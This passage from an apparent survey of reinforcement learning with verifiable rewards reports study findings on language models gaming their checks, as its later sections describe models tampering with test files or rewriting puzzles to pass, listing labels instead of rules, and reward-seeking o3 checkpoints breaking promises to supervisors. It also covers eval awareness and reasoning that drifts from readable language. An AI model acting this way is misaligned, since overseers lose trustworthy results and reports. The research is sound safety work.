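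Barakat and colleagues point to code-generation experiments where this happened with a method from *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025). That paper also reports a remedy: gradually lowering k during training raised both pass@1 and pass@k. This is consistent with the Enigmata results, where ordinary RLVR after pass@k training gave the best scores. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) also shows that the method's estimator takes positive steps on some incorrect attempts. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) proposes a version whose advantages average zero, because the original can overestimate them.

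### Curricula and rewritten problems

If every attempt in a group fails, all the formulas above give an advantage of zero. NAPO, described earlier, avoids this by penalising some failures more than others. Another option is to change which problems the model trains on.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measure how many attempts a model needs to solve each training problem. They sort the problems into five bands: solved on the first attempt, within 8, within 32, within 256, or not at all in 256. A stronger model then writes solutions to ten problems that took more than 32 attempts and ten that were never solved. After brief fine-tuning on these solutions, the original model trains with GRPO on a chosen range of bands. The range must include enough problems of the kind the model sometimes solves. Among ranges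 that meet this condition, those with more very hard problems take priority. The cycle runs three times, with new measurements each time.

Cai and colleagues tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on mathematics. Averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, the curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points from its level before training, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's pass@256 on MATH500 fell from 73.6% to 55.4% with ordinary RLVR and rose to 88.0% with the curriculum. Qwen3-8B, however, scored higher on the same test with ordinary RLVR (96.4%) than with the curriculum (94.8%), and its pass@1 was 12 points lower with the curriculum.

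The gains are large, but the starting scores are suspiciously low. Before training, Qwen3-8B solved none of AIME 2024 at pass@1 and 23.3% at pass@256, while Hu and colleagues reported accuracy of at least 75% on AIME for a Qwen3-8B model that could write up to 20,480 tokens. A length limit, the answer format or something else in the test may have hidden abilities the models already had. Ordinary RLVR was also trained without solutions from a stronger model, so the comparison does not separate the effect of those solutions from the effect of the choice of problems.

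*Beyond Pass@1*, by Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), creates new problems instead of reordering old ones. In their method, SvS, the model uses its correct solutions to a problem to write variants of that problem with the same answer. For example, a problem might ask for the larger of two numbers that add up to 10 and multiply to 21. A variant could ask for the longer side of a rectangle with a perimeter of 20 and an area of 21. The answer to both is 7, so the grader needs no new reference answer.

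The fresh problems in SvS kept entropy from falling as far as it did with standard RLVR. Pass@32 was 18.3 points higher than with standard RLVR on AIME 2024 and 22.8 points higher on AIME 2025. Liang and colleagues also report gains on code, and tested models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The AIME gains are relative to standard RLVR, so they do not show how far SvS exceeds the starting model. SvS also needs a correct solution before it can write a variant, so it cannot directly help with a problem the model never solves. If a variant is badly written, its true answer may differ from the one the grader expects.

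### Worked examples and strategy hints

A model may succeed more often if the prompt includes help. Training on the successful attempts then raises π(y | x, c), the probability of solution y given problem x and help c. In use, the model gets no help, so the probability that matters is π(y | x). Both probabilities depend on the same parameters, so raising the first may raise the second, but the model could also learn to solve the problem only when it has help.

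Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by withdrawing the help gradually. At step t of T, each prompt includes two worked examples with probability

p_t = 0.5 × (1 − (t − 1)/(T − 1))

The share of prompts that contain examples falls from half at the start of training to none at the end, so even early on the model practises on many problems without help.

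They tested the method on Q, a programming language for financial databases that evaluates expressions from right to left and rarely appears in public code. They started with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had extra pre-training on Q. They trained it on 542 problems, giving partial credit for each unit test it passed and a bonus for passing all five. The test set had 136 problems, and the test prompts included examples only in the second row.

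| Model | Valid Q code | Unit tests passed | Problems solved, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.1% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Starting model with examples | 4.3% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| GRPO | 89.1% | 27.3% | 5.0% |
| GRPO with withdrawn examples | 80.9% | 43.0% | 26.3% |

Ordinary GRPO mostly taught the model to write valid code. When training included examples, the model learned to solve five times as many problems, although similar examples had barely helped it before training. A few extra successes early in training may have been enough to start improvement that continued after the examples were removed.

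Results on puzzles were less consistent. With GRPO, the examples improved the scores of two 3-billion-parameter models on all five tasks. With RLOO, they raised accuracy on word sorting from 20.3% to 67.3% but lowered it on matrix operations from 8.7% to 1.7%. Agashe and colleagues suggest that the examples have to suit the task.

Hints can also be much less specific than worked examples. In *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) give attempts at the same problem different hints, such as "Generating functions" or "Pythagorean theorem". GPT-4o-mini writes two hints per problem, and nobody checks them. On average, half of the attempts get no hint.

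To make the model succeed without hints, they add a second term to the loss:

L = L_RL − 0.1 × E[A log π(y | x)]

L_RL is the usual loss, calculated with the hint in the prompt. The second term takes the same attempt, removes the hint from the prompt and adjusts the attempt's probability according to its advantage. If a hint leads to a successful solution, that solution becomes more likely without the hint too. The second term is a form of imitation, since the model did not sample the attempt from the problem alone. Average accuracy on four mathematics test sets fell from 59.8% to 56.0% without this term, and to 53.6% when its weight was 0.5 instead of 0.1.

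Lee and colleagues compared their method, NudgeRL, with GRPO at four group sizes. They trained the code model on earlier LiveCodeBench problems and tested it on version 6. All scores are pass@1.

| Training | Qwen3-4B, mathematics | OLMo-3-7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 40.2% | 22.5% | 29.9% |
| GRPO, 8 attempts | 45.4% | 26.8% | 30.8% |
| GRPO, 16 attempts | 47.0% | 27.9% | 31.5% |
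| GRPO, 32 attempts | 48.7% | 28.1% | 31.4% |
| GRPO, 64 attempts | 45.1% | 16.0% | 31.7% |
| NudgeRL, 8 attempts | 48.9% | 28.5% | 33.5% |

On Qwen3-4B, NudgeRL matched GRPO with 32 attempts while using about a third of the computation. When Lee and colleagues chose the two hints that helped most on each problem, accuracy was 55.2%, compared with 59.8% for randomly chosen hints and 55.7% for ordinary GRPO. This suggests that the benefit came from the variety of the hints rather than how helpful each one was.

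The result depends heavily on λ, a setting that controls the slight extra credit NudgeRL gives to successes from hints that work more often. Accuracy was 59.8% at λ = 1.1 and 56.7% at λ = 1, where hints have no effect on credit. The configuration lists a single random seed, so part of that difference may be chance.

### Attempts from another model

A stronger model can supply solutions that the model in training would almost never sample. One way to use these solutions is to add them to the GRPO group. If seven of the model's own attempts fail and the added solution succeeds, it receives an advantage of +2.65. If the model's own attempts all succeed too, every advantage is zero and the added solution has no effect.

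Distillation trains the model to imitate a stronger model's solutions, even on problems the model can already solve. When a group mixes an outside solution with the model's own attempts, the outside solution has less influence as the model improves, and the model's own failures also contribute to the update.

The probability ratio in GRPO's objective suppresses the steps that the model in training would not have found by itself. If the stronger model gave a token a probability of 90% and the model in training gives it 1%, the ratio is about 0.011, so the update for that token shrinks by a factor of 90. Removing the ratio restores the signal but makes the update more like imitation.

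Another method gives the model the beginning of a stronger model's solution and lets it write the rest. Lee and colleagues tried this with solutions from DeepSeek-R1, revealing 5% to 25% of each. Average accuracy on the two AIME sets was between 37.3% and 40.1%, no better than the 40.6% they obtained from ordinary GRPO with eight attempts. NudgeRL reached 43.8%. However, the original version of the partial-solution method chooses how much to reveal for each problem, and their test did not reproduce this.

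Cai and colleagues' curriculum keeps outside solutions separate from reinforcement learning. It uses 20 of them per round, or 60 in all, in a short fine-tuning stage, then uses GRPO to make the new approaches reliable. This very small-scale distillation avoids the problem with the ratio, and Cai and colleagues argue that it also carries less risk of forgetting than full distillation.

### Longer runs and larger groups

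A longer run gives rare successes more chances to appear, but a KL penalty against the starting model increasingly restricts further change as the trained model moves away from it. ProRL, an extended training run from 2025, periodically replaced the penalty's reference model with a recent copy of the model in training.

The earlier example of the optimum under a KL penalty shows how much difference this could make. With β = 0.1, a solution that starts at a probability of 10⁻¹² reaches only 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ after one stage of training. If each later stage used the previous stage's model as its reference, the probability would rise to 0.05% after the second stage and 91% after the third. As before, the calculation ignores how the model would find the first successes.

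A reset also removes the pull towards the original model. If the model has stopped using an approach by the time of the reset, the new reference gives that approach little probability, and the penalty no longer helps to bring it back. This may be one reason ProRL lost more problems than it gained in the counts by Wu and colleagues. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* found that long runs of standard RLVR can also lose problems they had gained earlier.

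Sampling more attempts per problem also has limits. An attempt with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being sampled is missing from 99.2% of groups of eight and 93.8% of groups of 64. In the runs by Lee and colleagues, accuracy on mathematics rose as the number of attempts increased to 32 but fell at 64, where OLMo-3-7B ended well below its starting score. All runs had the same number of steps, so those with 64 attempts used about eight times as much compute as those with eight. On code, increasing the number of attempts from eight to 64 raised the score by less than a point.

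The sharp drop at 64 may reflect unstable training in these runs, not a general limit. This differs from the locked-chest puzzles, where larger groups hurt because a fixed budget then covered fewer problems. Chen and colleagues found that pass@k training kept improving with more attempts, so the effect of group size also depends on how the method uses the extra successes.

### Gains over the starting model

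A limit on response length can change the outcome of a comparison with the starting model. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) compared DeepScaleR-1.5B, an RLVR-trained model, with its starting model on 1,000 problems. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the starting model never overtook the trained one. At 16,000 tokens it did, but the difference could have been chance, and at 32,000 the result was statistically supported. Starting models tend to write longer responses, so a short limit cuts off more of their attempts. Cheng and colleagues used a limit of about 8,000 tokens, so even their small gains over the starting model may be overstated.

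The theorem-proving results are the strongest evidence that a method can raise pass@k above the starting model's. The gain of 5.7 points at pass@128 is about 11 of the 200 theorems, and a lucky guess cannot pass Lean's proof check. Pass@k training also beat the starting model on puzzles, including on KORBench, where ordinary RLVR made no difference. The curriculum shows the largest gains at 256 attempts, but they depend on outside solutions and on doubtful scores for the starting model.

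The entropy term mostly slows the decline. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) states that its method, PBA, preserves solutions the starting model could already find and does not discover new ones. That may be enough for someone who wants better single-attempt accuracy without losing the model's range.

The reported gains on code from worked examples and strategy hints are in pass@1, so they don't show whether these methods make previously unsolvable problems solvable. In the Q experiment, the starting model failed all five attempts at each of 136 problems. But if it had a 0.4% chance of success per attempt on every problem, it could still solve about 64% of them within 256 attempts.

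## What else is reinforced when only the outcome is graded

An outcome-only grader checks the result of an attempt, not how the model reached it. It can reward lucky guesses in question answering, and in the rewrite grammar it led rejection fine-tuning to copy invalid steps. It can also reward an attempt that succeeds through a flaw in the grader or the task, which is called reward hacking. GRPO reinforces an exploit that passes just as it does any other success, so if the model samples it once, the update makes it more likely and later groups tend to contain more of it.

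A check that is too narrow can reinforce shortcuts. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes tasks in which a model must find a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Models trained with RLVR stopped looking for rules and instead listed the right label for each train. The grader accepted these lists because it checked only the labels.

### Exploits learned with and without examples

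*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) turns the Countdown number puzzle into a small coding task with a deliberate flaw. The model can edit both the puzzle file and the test file, so it can earn the reward by solving the puzzle or by tampering with either file. A separate check against the original puzzle, never used in training, shows which it did.

Khalifa and colleagues trained eight instruction-tuned models on this task with GRPO. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to exploit the flaw. The other six got better at solving the puzzles.

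The researchers then fine-tuned the models on a stronger model's solutions before reinforcement learning, as is common. They collected solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test, of which about 190 (1.2%) were exploits. After fine-tuning, the models still almost never exploited the flaw. But during reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B came to exploit it in 80–90% of attempts, although neither had learned to without the examples. Llama-3.1-8B still did not learn to, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%.

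The examples probably mattered because they made the exploit common enough to sample. Training made five passes over about 4,000 puzzles, with eight attempts per puzzle in each pass, for a total of about 160,000 attempts. An exploit with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would appear once or twice, while one with a probability of 1 in 100 would appear about 1,600 times.

Fine-tuning also seems to have influenced which exploit the model used.

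| | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fine-tuned first |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that exploited the flaw, temperature 1 | 60.0% | 85.0% |
| Attempts that exploited the flaw, greedy decoding | 60.7% | 96.3% |
| Exploits that tampered with the test | 0% | about 100% |
| Exploits that altered the puzzle | 100% | about 0% |

One model had seen examples, and it tampered with the test, as o4-mini had sometimes done. The model without examples changed the puzzle into one it could solve. The two models also differ in size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the examples.

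The share of exploits in the fine-tuning examples mattered more than their number. Llama-3.2-3B exploited the flaw in fewer than 20% of attempts after fine-tuning on about 190 exploits among 15,599 solutions, but in about 80% after fine-tuning on 100 exploits among 2,000.

The behaviour carried over to ordinary coding problems. On HumanEval, Khalifa and colleagues showed the models up to three tests per problem and used a judge model to find code that merely fitted those tests. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share of such code rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. This exploit differs from the one used during training, so the model had learned something more general than a single exploit.

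Removing the exploits from the fine-tuning data worked best. Exploits then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than with any other remedy. Lowering the reward for detected tampering kept exploits below 20% while the model continued to get better at solving puzzles. But a detector that affects the reward becomes part of the grader, so training can reinforce exploits that the detector misses.

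### How soon exploits take over

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied how quickly exploits spread through a training run. The team trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on LeetCode problems, in 325 runs covering 33 combinations of settings. In most runs, a flaw in the grading let the model influence its own test. In the others, the grader accepted code that only fitted the visible examples. Deng and colleagues define onset as the first training step at which at least half of the attempts exploit the flaw.

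A model that exploited the flaw more often than another before training could still take much longer to reach onset. Onset also depended on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem, and it varied between runs with identical settings.

One likely reason is that GRPO gives a successful attempt a larger advantage when fewer attempts in its group succeed. The table assumes an all-or-nothing reward and a group of 16 attempts, one of which exploits the flaw.

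| Honest solutions among the other 15 | Advantage of the exploit |
|---|---|
| 0 | +3.87 |
| 3 | +1.73 |
| 7 | +1.00 |
| 11 | +0.58 |
| 15 | 0 |

An exploit gains most on problems that the model cannot solve honestly.

Exploits began earlier when training started with easy problems than under many other orderings. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is because the hard problems then come late in training, and genuine solutions to them are too rare to compete with exploits.

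More attempts per problem also made the exploit appear earlier in training. If the model exploits the flaw in 0.5% of attempts, a group of 16 attempts has a 7.7% chance of containing at least one exploit, and a group of 64 has a 27% chance. The number of problems per step stayed the same, so runs with larger groups also had more attempts in total. In the locked-chest puzzles, where the total was fixed, larger groups had made a rare behaviour harder to learn.

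SimHack is a simulator that predicts onset without a full training run. It gives each problem a probability of a correct attempt, an exploit and anything else. At each step it draws attempts from these probabilities, then adjusts the probabilities for all problems using effects estimated from real runs. After fitting it to ten runs of the smaller model, Deng and colleagues predicted the median onset for eight training setups of the larger one, with an average error of 11.3%. Predicting five real runs from five others with the same setup gave an error of 23.5%, which shows how much onset depends on chance. Four problem orders that they designed and chose with the simulator delayed onset by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard orders, but did not remove the flaw.

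Models differ in how readily they find exploits. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes experiments with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Qwen models learned to use the exploits very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for flaws. In fine-tuning experiments, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models extended what they had learned about exploits to new problems much more readily than Qwen models did.

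A model that explores more widely finds flaws in the grader as well as correct solutions. A curriculum that favours very hard problems trains the model more on problems where correct solutions are rare and exploits add the most reward. The method by He and colleagues gives extra credit for rare successes, so it would also give extra credit to a rare exploit. Their theorem-proving experiments largely avoided this danger because Lean checks every step of a proof. Most test suites for code protect against exploits much less well.

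### Graders that can prove only failure

A failed test proves that a program is wrong, but a program that passes a few tests may still be wrong. Xu, He and colleagues (2026) call such checks one-sided in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*. They measured the errors of several checks on attempts Qwen3-4B made before reinforcement learning.

| Task and check | Rejected attempts that were wrong | Accepted attempts that were wrong | Share of wrong attempts rejected |
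|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, public tests | 100% | 24.0% | 89.2% |
| TACO (programming problems), public tests | 100% | 64.5% | 87.9% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles), format and constraint checks | 100% | 73.0% | 34.8% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics), the model looks for its own errors | 95.8% | 46.3% | 12.5% |

Almost all the rejected programs were wrong, but so were many of the accepted ones. On TACO, nearly two thirds of the accepted programs failed the full tests, so ordinary RLVR would have rewarded more wrong programs than right ones.

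The method that Xu and colleagues propose, NOPO, trains only on rejected attempts. The loss for a rejected attempt y at problem x is

L = (2/β) log(1 + ρ^β)

where ρ = π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) is the attempt's current probability divided by its probability under a reference model, and β sets how sharply the penalty fades. The push against the attempt is proportional to 2ρ^β/(1 + ρ^β). With β = 1, the push is 1 when the two probabilities are equal and 0.18 once the attempt has become a tenth as likely as under the reference model. Training therefore spends little effort on mistakes that it has already made rare.

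NOPO then multiplies the loss by the share of the group's attempts that the grader accepted. If four of 16 pass, the weight is 0.25, and if none pass, it is zero. Suppressing a failure moves its probability to other responses, and when every attempt has failed, there is no evidence that those other responses are any better. NAPO, described in an earlier section, instead draws extra training signal from groups where every attempt failed.

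The next table gives results for Qwen3-4B, trained with public tests only. The weighted method gives accepted attempts a small positive weight, much like the version Zhu and colleagues tested, which weighted successes at one tenth.

| Training | CodeContests, pass@1 / pass@512 | LiveCodeBench, pass@1 / pass@512 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 25.0% / 51.1% | 26.0% / 42.3% |
| GRPO | 37.2% / 48.5% | 29.4% / 41.7% |
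| Weighted | 22.4% / 63.6% | 26.2% / 48.6% |
| NOPO | 26.9% / 67.0% | 25.3% / 50.9% |

Within 512 attempts, NOPO solved many more problems than the starting model, which is evidence of expansion on real code, while GRPO solved slightly fewer than the starting model. With one attempt, NOPO barely differed from the starting model, but GRPO was clearly better on CodeContests. NOPO's gains from training on CodeContests also carried over to three other code benchmarks, where its average pass@16 was 29.5%, compared with 23.7% before training and 23.3% for GRPO.

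NOPO needs a grader that catches most failures. On OlympiadBench, where Qwen3-8B detected only 8.8% of its own wrong solutions, GRPO scored slightly higher than NOPO at pass@16 (77.0% against 76.5%).

Training only on failures also does not remove exploits that pass the check. Suppose 90% of a model's attempts fail the check, 9% are correct and 1% are exploits that pass. If training halves the share of failures, and correct solutions and exploits split the freed probability in proportion to their original shares, exploits rise to 5.5%. NOPO does not directly reward exploits, but they can still become more common along with the correct solutions.

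### Unrewarded habits

A habit can spread without exploiting a flaw if it tends to appear in successful attempts. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be 1 if an attempt shows the habit and 0 if it does not, and let ω be the attempt's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The change in how often the habit appears is then

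ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

If 10% of attempts show the habit and an update makes those attempts 1.5 times as likely on average, the share showing it rises to 15%, and the covariance is 0.05. If no attempt can show the habit, the covariance is zero and the share stays at zero. The equation holds for any update, so it measures how much a habit spreads but not why attempts with that habit did better.

Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on arithmetic questions with four answer options. The prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. A weak model gets more reward by copying suggestions that are right half the time than by guessing among four options, so the reward unintentionally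 favoured copying. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a habit more common.

### Language drift

An outcome-only reward also puts no direct pressure on the model to write readable reasoning. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define language drift as the distance between human language and the model's output:

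LD(π) = E[KL(P_human(· | x) ‖ π(· | x))]

Here E is the average over prompts x, and both distributions cover the written reasoning and the final answer together.

They prove that a reinforcement learning run can drift arbitrarily far from human language even if its expected reward never falls. They also prove that a supervised fine-tuning run stays within a fixed distance of human language if its loss never rises, because the model must stay close to fixed example texts. Finally, they prove that loosening any cap on drift allows a higher maximum reward.

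The third result is weaker than it sounds, because drift also counts changes in the final answer. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time and give the same wrong answer the other 10%. A model that gives the wrong answer 1% of the time has a drift of 0.14 nats, and one that gives it once in a million times has a drift of 1.06 nats, even if both write the same clear reasoning. Sullivan and Koller argue that if a model's answers change while its reasoning stays the same, the meaning of the reasoning has changed, but the theorem does not show that better answers require less readable text.

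Their experiments address readability more directly. They trained three small base models on GSM8K with RLVR and with supervised fine-tuning, using five random seeds for each. Base models often keep writing after their answer and invent more questions, so the table's first column counts a response as correct if either its first or last answer is correct.

| Model | Correct before training | Correct after RLVR | Readability of RLVR reasoning relative to fine-tuning |
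|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | −0.24 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | +0.02 |

To measure readability, Sullivan and Koller gave three other models parts of the reasoning, without the question, and checked how often they could guess the final answer. A negative score means that they guessed it less often from the RLVR model's reasoning. Qwen's reasoning stayed readable. It could already solve most of the problems, and much of what it learned in training was to stop after the answer. Llama and Gemma had to improve much more, and their reasoning became harder to follow. The pattern held among checkpoints with similar accuracy. Llama's and Gemma's reasoning was also harder to follow after RLVR than after fine-tuning when the reader was another run of the same model that differed only in its random seed.

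Sullivan and Koller conclude that odd language appears when training can't draw the solution out of the starting model. But they tested only three models, so other differences between model families could explain the result. The tasks also weren't entirely new to the two models that drifted. An 8% success rate gives training plenty of correct attempts to reinforce, so Llama's improvement could be sharpening in the sense used here.

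*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that RLVR made Qwen2.5 models more accurate, but did not reliably make their answers depend more on the written reasoning or make that reasoning enough for a reader to reach the answer. Adding rewards for these two properties improved both, and the models were as accurate as with ordinary RLVR.

### Reward-seeking

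A model can exploit a flaw without representing the grader at all. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes this from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts accordingly. A reward-seeking model may avoid an exploit because it expects the grader to catch it. Its behaviour then looks as intended, and training rewards it as much as a model that is trying to do the task.

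Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measure reward-seeking by changing what a model believes about its grader. They fine-tune two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and in the other these preferences are reversed. The model is reward-seeking to the extent that the copies' behavior differs in the direction of the grader's supposed preference.

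Researchers applied the method to checkpoints from an OpenAI o3 reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model must either keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to finish the task.

| Checkpoint | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

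The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The tendency to side with the grader also rose during training when averaged over 14 coding evaluations, though the trend varied between evaluations. The models' behaviour changed comparatively little when the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities, such as users and developers. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have made the models more responsive to graders in particular.

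A version of gpt-oss-120b trained to exploit flaws shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Learning to exploit flaws may therefore make a model more reward-seeking in general.

The test does not distinguish between a model that values the grader's approval in itself and one that pursues it to protect some other aim. OpenAI, which took part in the research, notes that either may be true of a reward-seeking model.

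In December 2026, vigji reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* that the effect did not replicate when they tried the method on Olmo 3, whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after RLVR. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, so it is unclear why the results differed.

RLVR may still have changed how Olmo responds to evaluation. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* (2026) compared two 32-billion-parameter versions that were the same except that one had about three more weeks of RLVR. That version said about twice as often that it might be in a test, though this does not show that it changes its behaviour to suit the grader. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026), Apollo Research reported that another model, GLM-5.3, occasionally reasons about how its actions in training will shape later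 models.
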